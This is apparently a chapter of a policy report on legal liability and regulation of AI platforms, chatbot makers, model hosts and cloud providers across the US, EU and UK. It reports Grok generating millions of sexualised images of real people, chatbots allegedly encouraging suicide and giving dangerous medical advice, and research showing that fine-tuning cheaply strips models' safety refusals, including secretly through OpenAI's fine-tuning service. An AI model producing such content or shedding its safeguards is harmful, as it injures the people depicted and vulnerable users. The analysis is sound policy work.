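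Miers's argument does not fit a chatbot that invents a fact, because a user who asks for a senator's biography has not supplied the bribery conviction that the model makes up. Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also speak by rearranging words they have heard or read before, and that this does not excuse them from defamation. Nolan Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the law doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot. Miers's argument is stronger when the user wants the harmful result, as when someone asks for a fake nude of a classmate. But the words "in part" in Section 230 allow both the user and the company to be responsible.

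Judges have mostly faced the question in cases about advertising and moderation. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a platform does not lose immunity by using generative AI to moderate posts. The AI in that case only helped decide whether other people's posts stayed up.

Two rulings from the same judge on 24 March 2026 show how narrow the distinction between creating and spreading content can be. Both concerned fraudulent Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* said Meta's advertising tool had used AI to create some of the false text and images. The judge refused Section 230 immunity because the language was "still the creation of Meta", even though the scammers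 had inspired it. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and the judge granted immunity because the scammers alone had created the content.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost, because in June the judge held that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really a securities fraud claim, which federal law bars such plaintiffs from bringing under state law. Losing immunity therefore does not make a company liable, because the plaintiff must still prove a recognised legal wrong. This weakens the concern in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that denying immunity to AI systems would thwart their growth, but does not remove it, because defending even a weak case is expensive.

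Lawsuits may be becoming more expensive for platforms to defend. On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, objects that the law was valuable mainly because it ended bad cases as early as possible. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts have become more reluctant to dismiss generative AI cases early. In July Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

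Under these early rulings, a platform is unlikely to be immune for words or images that its model invents, but likely to be immune for user posts that its AI only ranks or moderates. An AI summary of someone else's false article falls between these two cases, and a court might ask whether the summary added anything defamatory.

### Notice and removal

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that carry users' content to have a process for removing these images. The person depicted, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal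 Trade Commission can seek about $53,000 in civil penalties per violation.

This law requires a platform to act without deciding whether the image is real. It also protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the material no right of appeal. A politician could therefore report an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and a cautious platform would have good reason to delete it. But the law defines intimate images narrowly, as those showing nudity or sexual acts, so a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini would usually not be covered.

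The EU's Digital Services Act covers every kind of illegal content and sets no fixed number of hours for removing it. A hosting service is not liable for a user's content if it doesn't know that the content is illegal, or if it removes the content quickly once it knows. A notice gives the service that knowledge if a diligent company could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A notice about a sexual image of a child easily meets that test, but one alleging that an app transfers data unlawfully may not.

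Britain has moved closer to the American deadline. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified and to prevent re-uploads. Individuals who fail to comply can face criminal liability, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

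All these rules rely on a victim finding the image, so they offer little protection when it circulates in a private group. They offer none when the harm comes from a private conversation with a chatbot, because there is nothing public to report.

### A duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act has further rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year how their service could spread illegal content or endanger children, among other harms, and do so again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

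The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, shows how the duty works. Meta's users had seen scam advertisements billions of times, including some in which AI-made versions of public figures claimed to have profited from an investment. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely and severe such scams were, or studied the tactics scammers repeatedly used. It also found the countermeasures weak, because Meta had not adapted its systems to detect fake accounts that posted advertisements in bulk. The Commission did not have to prove that Meta knew about any particular advertisement. The proposed remedies include verifying advertisers and exchanging warnings with banks. Meta can still reply before any final decision.

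Similar frauds lead to different results in the United States and Europe. In *Suddeth*, Meta was immune because the scammers had written the advertisements, but the European risk duty applies regardless of who wrote them. The American plaintiffs wanted compensation, however, which a European fine would not provide because the money goes to the public budget.

The UK's Online Safety Act places a comparable duty on search engines and services where users share content, whatever their size. Since March 2025 they have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the worst kinds. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

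Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. A companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve could meet all three conditions and so fall outside the Act. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Crime and Policing Act lets a minister extend the Online Safety Act to AI services to deal with illegal AI-generated content. That extension would still not clearly cover a conversation that is cruel but legal.

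### Grok on X

Elon Musk's company xAI trains the Grok chatbot and offers it as a separate app and website. In March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Anyone on X could ask Grok a question by replying to a post, and Grok answered publicly. One corporate group was therefore Grok's developer, its deployer and the platform where its answers appeared.

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress the people in other users' photographs. Grok often did so and posted the result beneath the original. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images of men, women and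 children in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

The larger estimate works out to about 270,000 images a day. At that rate, a platform could have met a 48-hour removal deadline for the first reports while more than half a million further images appeared. Victims also had to find the images themselves. Only a restriction on the model or on its connection to X could have prevented abuse on this scale.

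X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026 xAI said it had restricted the editing of pictures of real people in revealing clothing and blocked such images where they were illegal. These changes came within ten days of Ofcom's first contact with X and before any regulator had ruled. European officials were not convinced the changes were enough, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

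| Authority | Law | Whom it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | X as a platform | Opened 12 January 2026; still open |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | X as a very large platform | Opened 26 January 2026; undecided on 3 December |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection law | X and xAI, for developing and deploying Grok | Opened 3 February 2026 |
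| State of Minnesota | Ban on "nudification" tools | Whoever offers the tool | In force from 1 August 2026; later put on hold by an appeals court |

Ofcom's powers over an image made with Grok depended on where the user made it. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that an image shared on X counted as user-generated content, which the Online Safety Act covers. If the user made the same image in the standalone Grok app and could not share it there with other users, the Act did not cover its illegality, so Ofcom could not investigate xAI for it. Ofcom could still consider whether the app had kept children away from pornography. Creating such an image became a crime for the user on 6 February.

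The investigation of X has moved slowly. Ofcom researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). They found that accounts that had not passed X's age checks could see some of the pornography behind them, and X corrected the fault. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October Ofcom dropped the questions about children's access to legal but harmful material to concentrate on illegal content. By then the regulator had not issued even a provisional decision.

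The European case concerns whether X assessed the danger before it connected Grok to the network. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. If the Commission accepted X's omission, any large platform could avoid the duty by leaving its AI product out of the report. An earlier Commission case against X, over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, took two years to produce a €120 million fine in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

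### Cutting off a service in the UK

Fines may not deter a platform whose owner is willing to pay them or has no assets in Britain. The Online Safety Act therefore lets Ofcom ask a court for "business disruption measures". One kind of order requires payment providers or advertisers to stop dealing with a platform. Another can require internet access providers or app stores to block it. The court must find the order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK.

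These orders turn companies that did nothing wrong into gatekeepers, much as the FCC uses American carriers to exclude foreign robocallers. An order against advertisers could badly hurt X, which depends heavily on advertising, but a free tool run by volunteers would lose nothing from such an order. If access providers blocked the tool, users could get around the block by using a virtual private network, which makes their connection appear to come from another country.

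Blocking X would also cut millions of people off from a whole social network because of one feature. Ofcom has said that the law sets a high bar for such orders, and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely because of their effect on free expression. For the Grok images, a narrower order requiring X to disconnect the image tool would prevent more harm and restrict speech much less.

### Suits and bans aimed at the image tool

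Some of the people depicted have sued xAI in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists claims for design and manufacturing defects, negligence, public nuisance and defamation. A judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The defect claims concern how xAI built Grok, so they do not depend on treating X as the publisher of a user's post. If xAI claimed immunity, it would have to argue that the images Grok generated were someone else's content.

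Minnesota banned the AI nudification tool itself. Its statute allows a penalty of $500,000 each time someone unlawfully accesses or downloads a fake nude. xAI sued, arguing that the law would also cover satire and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. It calculated that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI also said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 for making child-exploitation images.

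Grok changed in Minnesota before any court had upheld the state's ban on AI nudification tools, according to Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026). On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, but did not decide the free-speech question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). An appeals court then sided with xAI and put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The EU and Britain have also banned such tools, and the EU's ban took effect in the first week of December 2026.

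Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not enforced its existing law. The criticism is fair for images that spread on X but weaker for a standalone undressing app, which may have too few users to fall under the rules on very large platforms and may never publish anything.

### Chatbot makers in court

Chatbot cases usually involve a private conversation, so there is no post to remove and often no separate platform to blame. Megan Garcia therefore argued that the chatbot was a defective product when she sued Character.AI over the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was fourteen when he died in February 2024, after months of intense conversations with the chatbot's characters. Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, which had close business ties to Character.AI.

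The defendants sought dismissal, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech, according to Futurism. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others proceed. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where it concerned ideas expressed in the conversations.

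That line is hard to draw. An age check is plainly a design choice. If a company trained a character to declare love often so that users keep talking, that habit is a design choice too, but the user experiences it as words. No jury decided where the line fell in *Garcia*, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The ruling remains useful to other plaintiffs, though it does not bind other courts.

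Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

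A claim that a company misled the public depends on what the company said about its product and what it knew. A state bringing such a claim does not need to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death, which is often the hardest part of a family's case. Section 230 is also a poor defence for OpenAI, because the company wrote its own safety statements. However, a company can reduce its exposure to these claims by promising less, without making its product safer.

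When a user hurts someone else, liability also depends on what the company could have known. A woman is suing OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known about the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Whether that defense holds depends largely on what the gunman wrote. A question about a campus timetable would not raise concern, but a stated intention to kill would be a reason to act if the company's systems could detect it.

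### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law has until now left it unclear whether software is a product. Directive 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, settles the question. Suppose a man in Lyon uses an AI app to calculate his insulin dose, and a fault in the app puts him in hospital. The app's maker is in Singapore and uses another company's model. The man's claim would go through these steps:

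1. **Is it a product?** Software counts, whether people download it or use it online. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity.
2. **Is the date right?** The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the preamble treats a substantial update by the maker as a new start.
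3. **Is it defective?** The test is whether it offers the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release.
4. **Is the damage covered?** Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data all count. Hurt feelings and purely financial losses do not.
5. **Can he prove it?** He must show the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that a defect is likely.
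6. **Whom can he sue?** The app's maker is liable, and so is the model's developer if the fault lay in the model. If the maker is outside the EU, the man can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Without either, he can sue a company that stored and shipped the product, which would rarely exist for software.

Distributors are last in line for liability under Article 8(3). If no liable company established in the EU can be identified, the injured person can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within one month of receiving the request is itself liable, even if it did not know the product was dangerous. The 1985 directive specified only a "reasonable time". The duty is easy to meet for a distributor that knows its suppliers, and it gives software shops a strong reason to refuse products from untraceable makers.

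The rules may be much less demanding for large app stores. Under Article 8(4), an online platform that lets consumers buy from traders has the distributor's duty only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform, or someone under its control, supplies it. Apple and Google could argue that the developer's name on each listing prevents that impression. Courts will have to decide whether the name is enough, and whether a store that reviews, signs and delivers every app is a distributor in its own right.

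The Directive also leaves open whether bad advice makes a chatbot defective. Its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours when the author meant minutes. A reader injured her foot, but the court held, under the 1985 rules, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker will cite that case. The injured user will reply that a newspaper only prints advice but a chatbot generates it, so a tendency to generate dangerous advice is a fault in how the software works. The insulin calculator does not raise this question because its purpose is to perform a calculation.

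The people whom Grok undressed in images might also have claims under these rules if they suffered a diagnosed psychological illness, because claimants do not have to be users of the product. Humiliation or damage to reputation alone would not be enough.

### Who can prevent bad medical advice most cheaply?

Lawyers and economists often assign liability to the "least-cost avoider", the person or company that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a factory can prevent a fire with a $100 valve while its neighbours would have to spend $10,000 on fireproof walls, the factory should pay for any fire damage, which gives it a reason to buy the valve.

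Liability is harder to assign in a medical case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor who says ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often along with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The pastor could have called a doctor. The developer could have trained the model to recommend urgent care for breathlessness or chest pain. A company that had built a spiritual adviser on the model could have told it not to discuss symptoms. The app store could have done little because it never saw the conversation.

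The principle does not pick one of them, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a million people a year describe possible clot symptoms to a chatbot, and bad answers injure 100 of them. Better training would cost the developer $2 million and prevent 60 injuries, or about $33,000 per injury prevented. If every user instead phoned a nurse at a cost of $20, the calls would cost $20 million and prevent 90 injuries, or about $222,000 per injury prevented, which makes the developer the cheaper avoider.

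Suppose the newly cautious model also sends 200,000 healthy people to emergency departments at $500 a visit. That adds $100 million and raises the cost of each injury prevented to $1.7 million. The phone call is now the cheaper precaution, although the pastor's own conversation has not changed. The result depends on how many false alarms a warning produces, which nobody can know before testing it.

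Which party can avoid the harm most cheaply also depends on what the user could reasonably have done. A doctor who uses ChatGPT can check its answer in a minute. A frightened man may not recognise that he needs to check, especially if the chatbot has reassured him in religious terms. If he posts the answer on a social network, where thousands of others rely on it, the network may become the cheapest avoider once a medical authority has flagged the post.

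In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed the more practical question of who is in the best position to compare the costs and act on the comparison. For common, recognisable emergencies, that is probably the developer, since it can test thousands of similar conversations while the pastor sees only his own. The developer has no such advantage for a rare condition that the user never mentioned, and making it pay in those cases would mainly encourage it to refuse medical questions, including those from people who have no doctor to call.

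## Model-hosting sites and cloud providers

A developer can correct a chatbot's dangerous medical advice only while it controls the model, which depends on how it distributes the model. Some developers publish the weights (the model's trained parameters) and then cannot see who runs the model, alters it or passes it on. Others keep the weights on servers and sell access over the internet, so whoever runs the servers can record, filter or refuse each customer's request.

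Some sites, such as Civitai, an American site for image-generating models, let people either download models or use them on the site. *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, from the technology news site 404 Media, describes how a company called OctoML generated images from Civitai users' prompts on Amazon's servers. OctoML executives had said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". Both companies introduced new measures after 404 Media's investigation. They could do so because every image passed through OctoML's system, but neither could stop a user who had downloaded the same model and ran it at home.

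### How hosts decide what to remove

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai handled controversial uploads up to late 2023. GitHub is a site for sharing software, including AI models.

Hugging Face's first major test came in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded "GPT-4chan", an open-weight language model he had trained on posts from a far-right board on the forum 4chan and used to post more than 30,000 messages there. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with warnings but without the button that let visitors try it. Staff then blocked it completely because they could not find a way to restrict it to researchers.

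In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. It said that the licence of some underlying software banned political uses. It later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had put pressure on anyone. GitHub had kept similar voice models available in Europe after a Chinese request in 2021. A host that enforces any condition a software author writes may remove satire that is legal in the host's own country.

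In 2021, GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to break into Microsoft's email software while hackers were exploiting the flaws. Security researchers objected, saying they publish such code to help people find and repair weaknesses. GitHub settled on a narrower policy, which targets the use of its own servers to deliver malicious software during an attack.

A host can judge a model by its maker's stated purpose, by known misuse, or by what people are likely to do with it. Gorwa and Veale compare these tests to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The stated purpose is the easiest to check but also the easiest to disguise. Civitai, for example, promised human review of new images from any model marked as depicting a real person or a child, which gave someone making a model for abuse an incentive not to mark it.

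The study identifies four tools that hosts used besides removal:

| Tool | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Requiring an account, or disabling the "try it" button | It has no effect after the download |
| Licence conditions | Forbidding undeclared realistic images of people | The host must interpret vague terms and enforce them |
| Added safety features | Filtering prompts or outputs | People who hold the weights can often remove the filter |
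| Open policy-making | Asking users to comment on draft rules | The people whom a model harms may not be users of the site |

European law did little to improve these decisions. The EU AI Act places its main duties on those who develop AI or use it professionally, and a host does neither when a user uploads a model. A host might count as a "distributor" under the Act, but Gorwa and Veale point out that this would conflict with the rules that protect online services from liability for their users' uploads. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023, and Hugging Face probably had fewer, so neither was large enough to fall under the Digital Services Act's rules on very large platforms. Hosts must still respond to notices about illegal content. Such notices work for a model built to make fake nudes of a named actress, but a notice about a general-purpose model would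 have to explain why the model itself is illegal when most of its uses are lawful.

### Payment companies and the Civitai ban

Payment companies did more than regulators to change Civitai. The site's rules had forbidden sexual images of real people since 2023, but it still hosted models that imitated celebrities and models that made pornography, which users could combine. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it also demonetised content that imitated real people and made it harder to find.

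The changes did not satisfy Civitai's card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai told users it would pause card payments from 23 May, so they could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership. Civitai then banned models designed to copy real people. The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the processors may not have been the only cause. Tensor.Art, a competitor, restricted pornographic and celebrity models soon afterwards and blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

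Civitai later announced that it could accept card payments again, through the processor Stripe, on a service called Civitai Green. It credited its moderation system, which let business partners see how much control it had over content. The company has an interest in praising its own moderation, but its account shows that a payment processor can make a host invest in moderation.

A payment processor's leverage resembles that of the radio stations through which the FCC controlled the networks in 1941, except that no public authority directs it. A processor can act within days and needs no proof that a law has been broken, so it can push out lawful adult material along with abuse. The people who made the lawful material have no court or regulator to appeal to. A processor also has no leverage over a free archive run by volunteers, because the archive has no card payments to lose.

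### Copies that outlast removal

Before the ban, Civitai hosted many models that imitated real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, or 15 percent, were adapters flagged as copying a real person's likeness. An adapter is a small add-on file that changes what a large model produces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) explains that people now need little time, computing power or skill to make one. Deepfake models became much more common on Civitai and Hugging Face in August 2024, when the image model Flux came out.

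Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual material made without the consent of the people it shows, but enforcement depends heavily on people reporting models.

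The ban still had some effect. If the two counts cover similar models, users re-uploaded only about one in seven of them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face was also much less convenient for casual users, because Civitai had shown them sample pictures from each model. But other users may have kept private copies, which a ban cannot delete.

More recently, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosts for image models that their makers advertised for harmful purposes, and counted 23,947 up to May 2026. The hosts themselves had copied about 41 percent of these models from one site to another, and about 12 percent remained available after the original host had banned them. Much of this continued availability depended on CivArchive, which lists models from other platforms, links to the files and publishes no content policy. Models moved there in large numbers on 24 April 2025, the day after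 Civitai tightened its rules.

The total overstates the number of dangerous models. Wang and colleagues counted versions and copies separately, and called a purpose harmful if at least one major host prohibited or restricted it. Three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, many of which would be legal. But the researchers also classified 1,105 as showing minors in sexual contexts and 935 as imitating real people. These two figures are probably too low, because the search relied on keywords, which some uploaders disguise.

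Hosts could make re-uploading harder by sharing fingerprints of the files they ban. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and identical files have the same one. Sharing them would stop a user from uploading an unchanged copy to another participating host. It would not stop someone who trained the model for a few more minutes, because changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, and it would not affect sites that refused to take part. In Kraakman's terms, hosts are unreliable gatekeepers because wrongdoers have good alternatives.

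### How long a closed model stays ahead

How much copying matters depends on what people can download. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights and sell access. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. An ability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to appear in a downloadable one within a year or so, partly through distillation.

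A rule that applies only after publication is badly suited to open-weight models, because people can keep and share the copies they have downloaded. Suppose 2,000 people a day download a new model, and officials need five days to discover that it can help design a pathogen and to order its removal. By then 10,000 copies exist, and anyone who has one can restore public access by uploading it to a host in another country. Acting faster would reduce the number of copies, but officials would still need every owner to delete theirs.

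Removing a model after publication reduces casual abuse, as with undressing apps, but it is far less useful when one determined person with one copy could cause a disaster. Only a duty that applies before publication can prevent the release of such a model. The developer could test the model first, or a host could hold back uploads from the most capable model families until someone had reviewed them, though a developer could still publish on its own website.

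### Four roles for cloud providers

Closed models, and large training runs of any kind, need data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the companies that rent out this computing power should help governments enforce AI rules, as banks already help to detect money laundering. They propose four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | Example |
|---|---|---|
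| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Stopping a spy from copying a model's weights |
| Record-keeper | Keeps basic records of who uses how much computing power | Showing investigators whether a customer failed to report a training run |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and claims | Confirming that a run stayed below a compute threshold |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off access | Refusing to run an unlicensed model |

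Heim and colleagues think providers could do much of this now, because they already measure each customer's use, and could probably also tell training from answering requests. Providers could not tell what data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues suggest further research on confidential computing, in which special hardware would let customers prove such facts without revealing the rest of their code and data.

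Cloud providers have weaker reasons to police developers than the banking comparison suggests. Google trains its models on its own cloud, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google have partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. A provider that cut off a leading developer could lose one of its largest customers and damage its investment. Heim and colleagues address part of the problem by proposing that the rules also cover a company's use of its own data centres. They warn that developers could move to countries without such rules, so the scheme would need international agreement.

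The United States took limited steps toward regulating cloud providers. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The department proposed rules in January 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules were final, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked. The revocation did not affect a January 2021 order that also told the department to write rules for identifying foreign customers, but that order does not bind cloud providers until the department completes the rules.

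Even the 2024 plan would have left out American customers, so a provider would have had to report a foreign company's training run but not an identical one by an American company. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the record-keeping to any domestic customer that used computing power at frontier scale.

### A few large customers and millions of small requests

Large training runs are easy for cloud providers to notice. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 32,000 advanced chips for 90 days if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million. A provider has few customers of that size and would normally already know their names, addresses and bank details.

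Answering a question takes almost no computation by comparison. A model with 37 billion active parameters uses about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, or 7.4 × 10¹³ FLOP for 1,000 tokens. A chip running at the same speed would do that in a fifth of a second. A question about making a nerve agent needs no more computation than a harmless one, so a provider can distinguish them only by reading the text.

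Ansari classifies 20 ways of governing AI systems while they run, a stage called inference. The ratings are based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

| Category | Purpose | Mechanisms | Rated deployable now | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Record what a system is doing | 6 | 4 | Counting tokens; linking requests to an account |
| Verification | Show that the records are trustworthy | 7 | 4 | Signing a model's instructions to other software; reporting test results |
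| Enforcement | Restrict what a system or customer can do | 7 | 7 | Filtering answers; limiting the number of requests; suspending a customer |

Ansari rates two of the other five mechanisms as two to three years away, including running a model inside sealed hardware that can prove which software it is running. Two more need five to ten years of research, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. The fifth, measuring the energy each request uses as a regulatory tool, is speculative.

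"Deployable" here means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on it. Reports of capability tests qualify, for example, although no outside party confirms the results. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an ordinary user with few resources, but only three against a user with the resources of a state. Against a state that runs the model on its own servers, Ansari rated none adequate and 17 inadequate, because the state controls the equipment that would do the monitoring. A person running an open-weight model on a home computer escapes monitoring just as easily, since no provider handles the requests.

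Run-time rules are nevertheless the only kind available to many governments. Few countries have a frontier developer or the data centres to train a frontier model, but nearly all have people who use one. Ansari notes that one request can involve a user, a provider, a data centre and a chip maker in four countries, so a government might need another government's help to get the provider's records.

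### The privacy cost

Checking individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than checking training runs, because request logs contain users' private conversations, while a record that a company rented 32,000 chips reveals only a business fact. Ansari compares monitoring requests to the surveillance of communications and finds it unsettled whether privacy laws such as the EU's would permit it in the detail that enforcement requires.

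Providers already keep some of this information. OpenAI stores the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default, though approved business customers can have their content excluded. A legal duty to search these logs and report suspicious users would change who sees the logs and affect many innocent people. Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 come from people trying to make weapons. A filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest would flag 900 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be dangerous.

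Those odds support blocking an answer automatically, since a wrongly refused customer can rephrase the question, but they are a poor basis for reporting the customer to the police. Reporting is easier to justify after a pattern of requests, or after a person at the company has reviewed the conversation.

### Regulating those who modify models

Even well-designed safeguards may not survive further training. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the risks from people and companies that modify somebody else's model. Research it reviews shows that a modifier can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals while keeping most of its abilities. Training on harmless, widely used data sometimes weakens the refusals by accident. Closed models are also vulnerable. Researchers used OpenAI's paid training service to secretly train GPT-4 to follow harmful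 instructions.

Modifiers can also make a model more capable. Most of the techniques in one set that Williams and colleagues cite improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A gain equivalent to twenty times the training compute could let a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both the European and American thresholds, match the scores expected of one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

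There is less evidence of actual harm. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases in which a modified model caused a particular injury, partly because investigators rarely learn which model someone used. The thousands of adapters on Civitai show that people commonly modify models for abusive purposes, at least for images, but not that modified language models have helped anyone build a weapon.

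Because too many people and companies modify AI models for a regulator to supervise them all, Williams and colleagues would regulate a modifier only if its changes were likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and a duty on it would meaningfully reduce that risk. Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models when the paper was written, many of them modified versions of others, and the modifiers ranged from students to multinational companies.

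As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give anyone who modifies a model a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 44,000 times the compute used to fine-tune s1. The rule exempts almost every hobbyist and small business, but also anyone who removes a model's safeguards using little compute.

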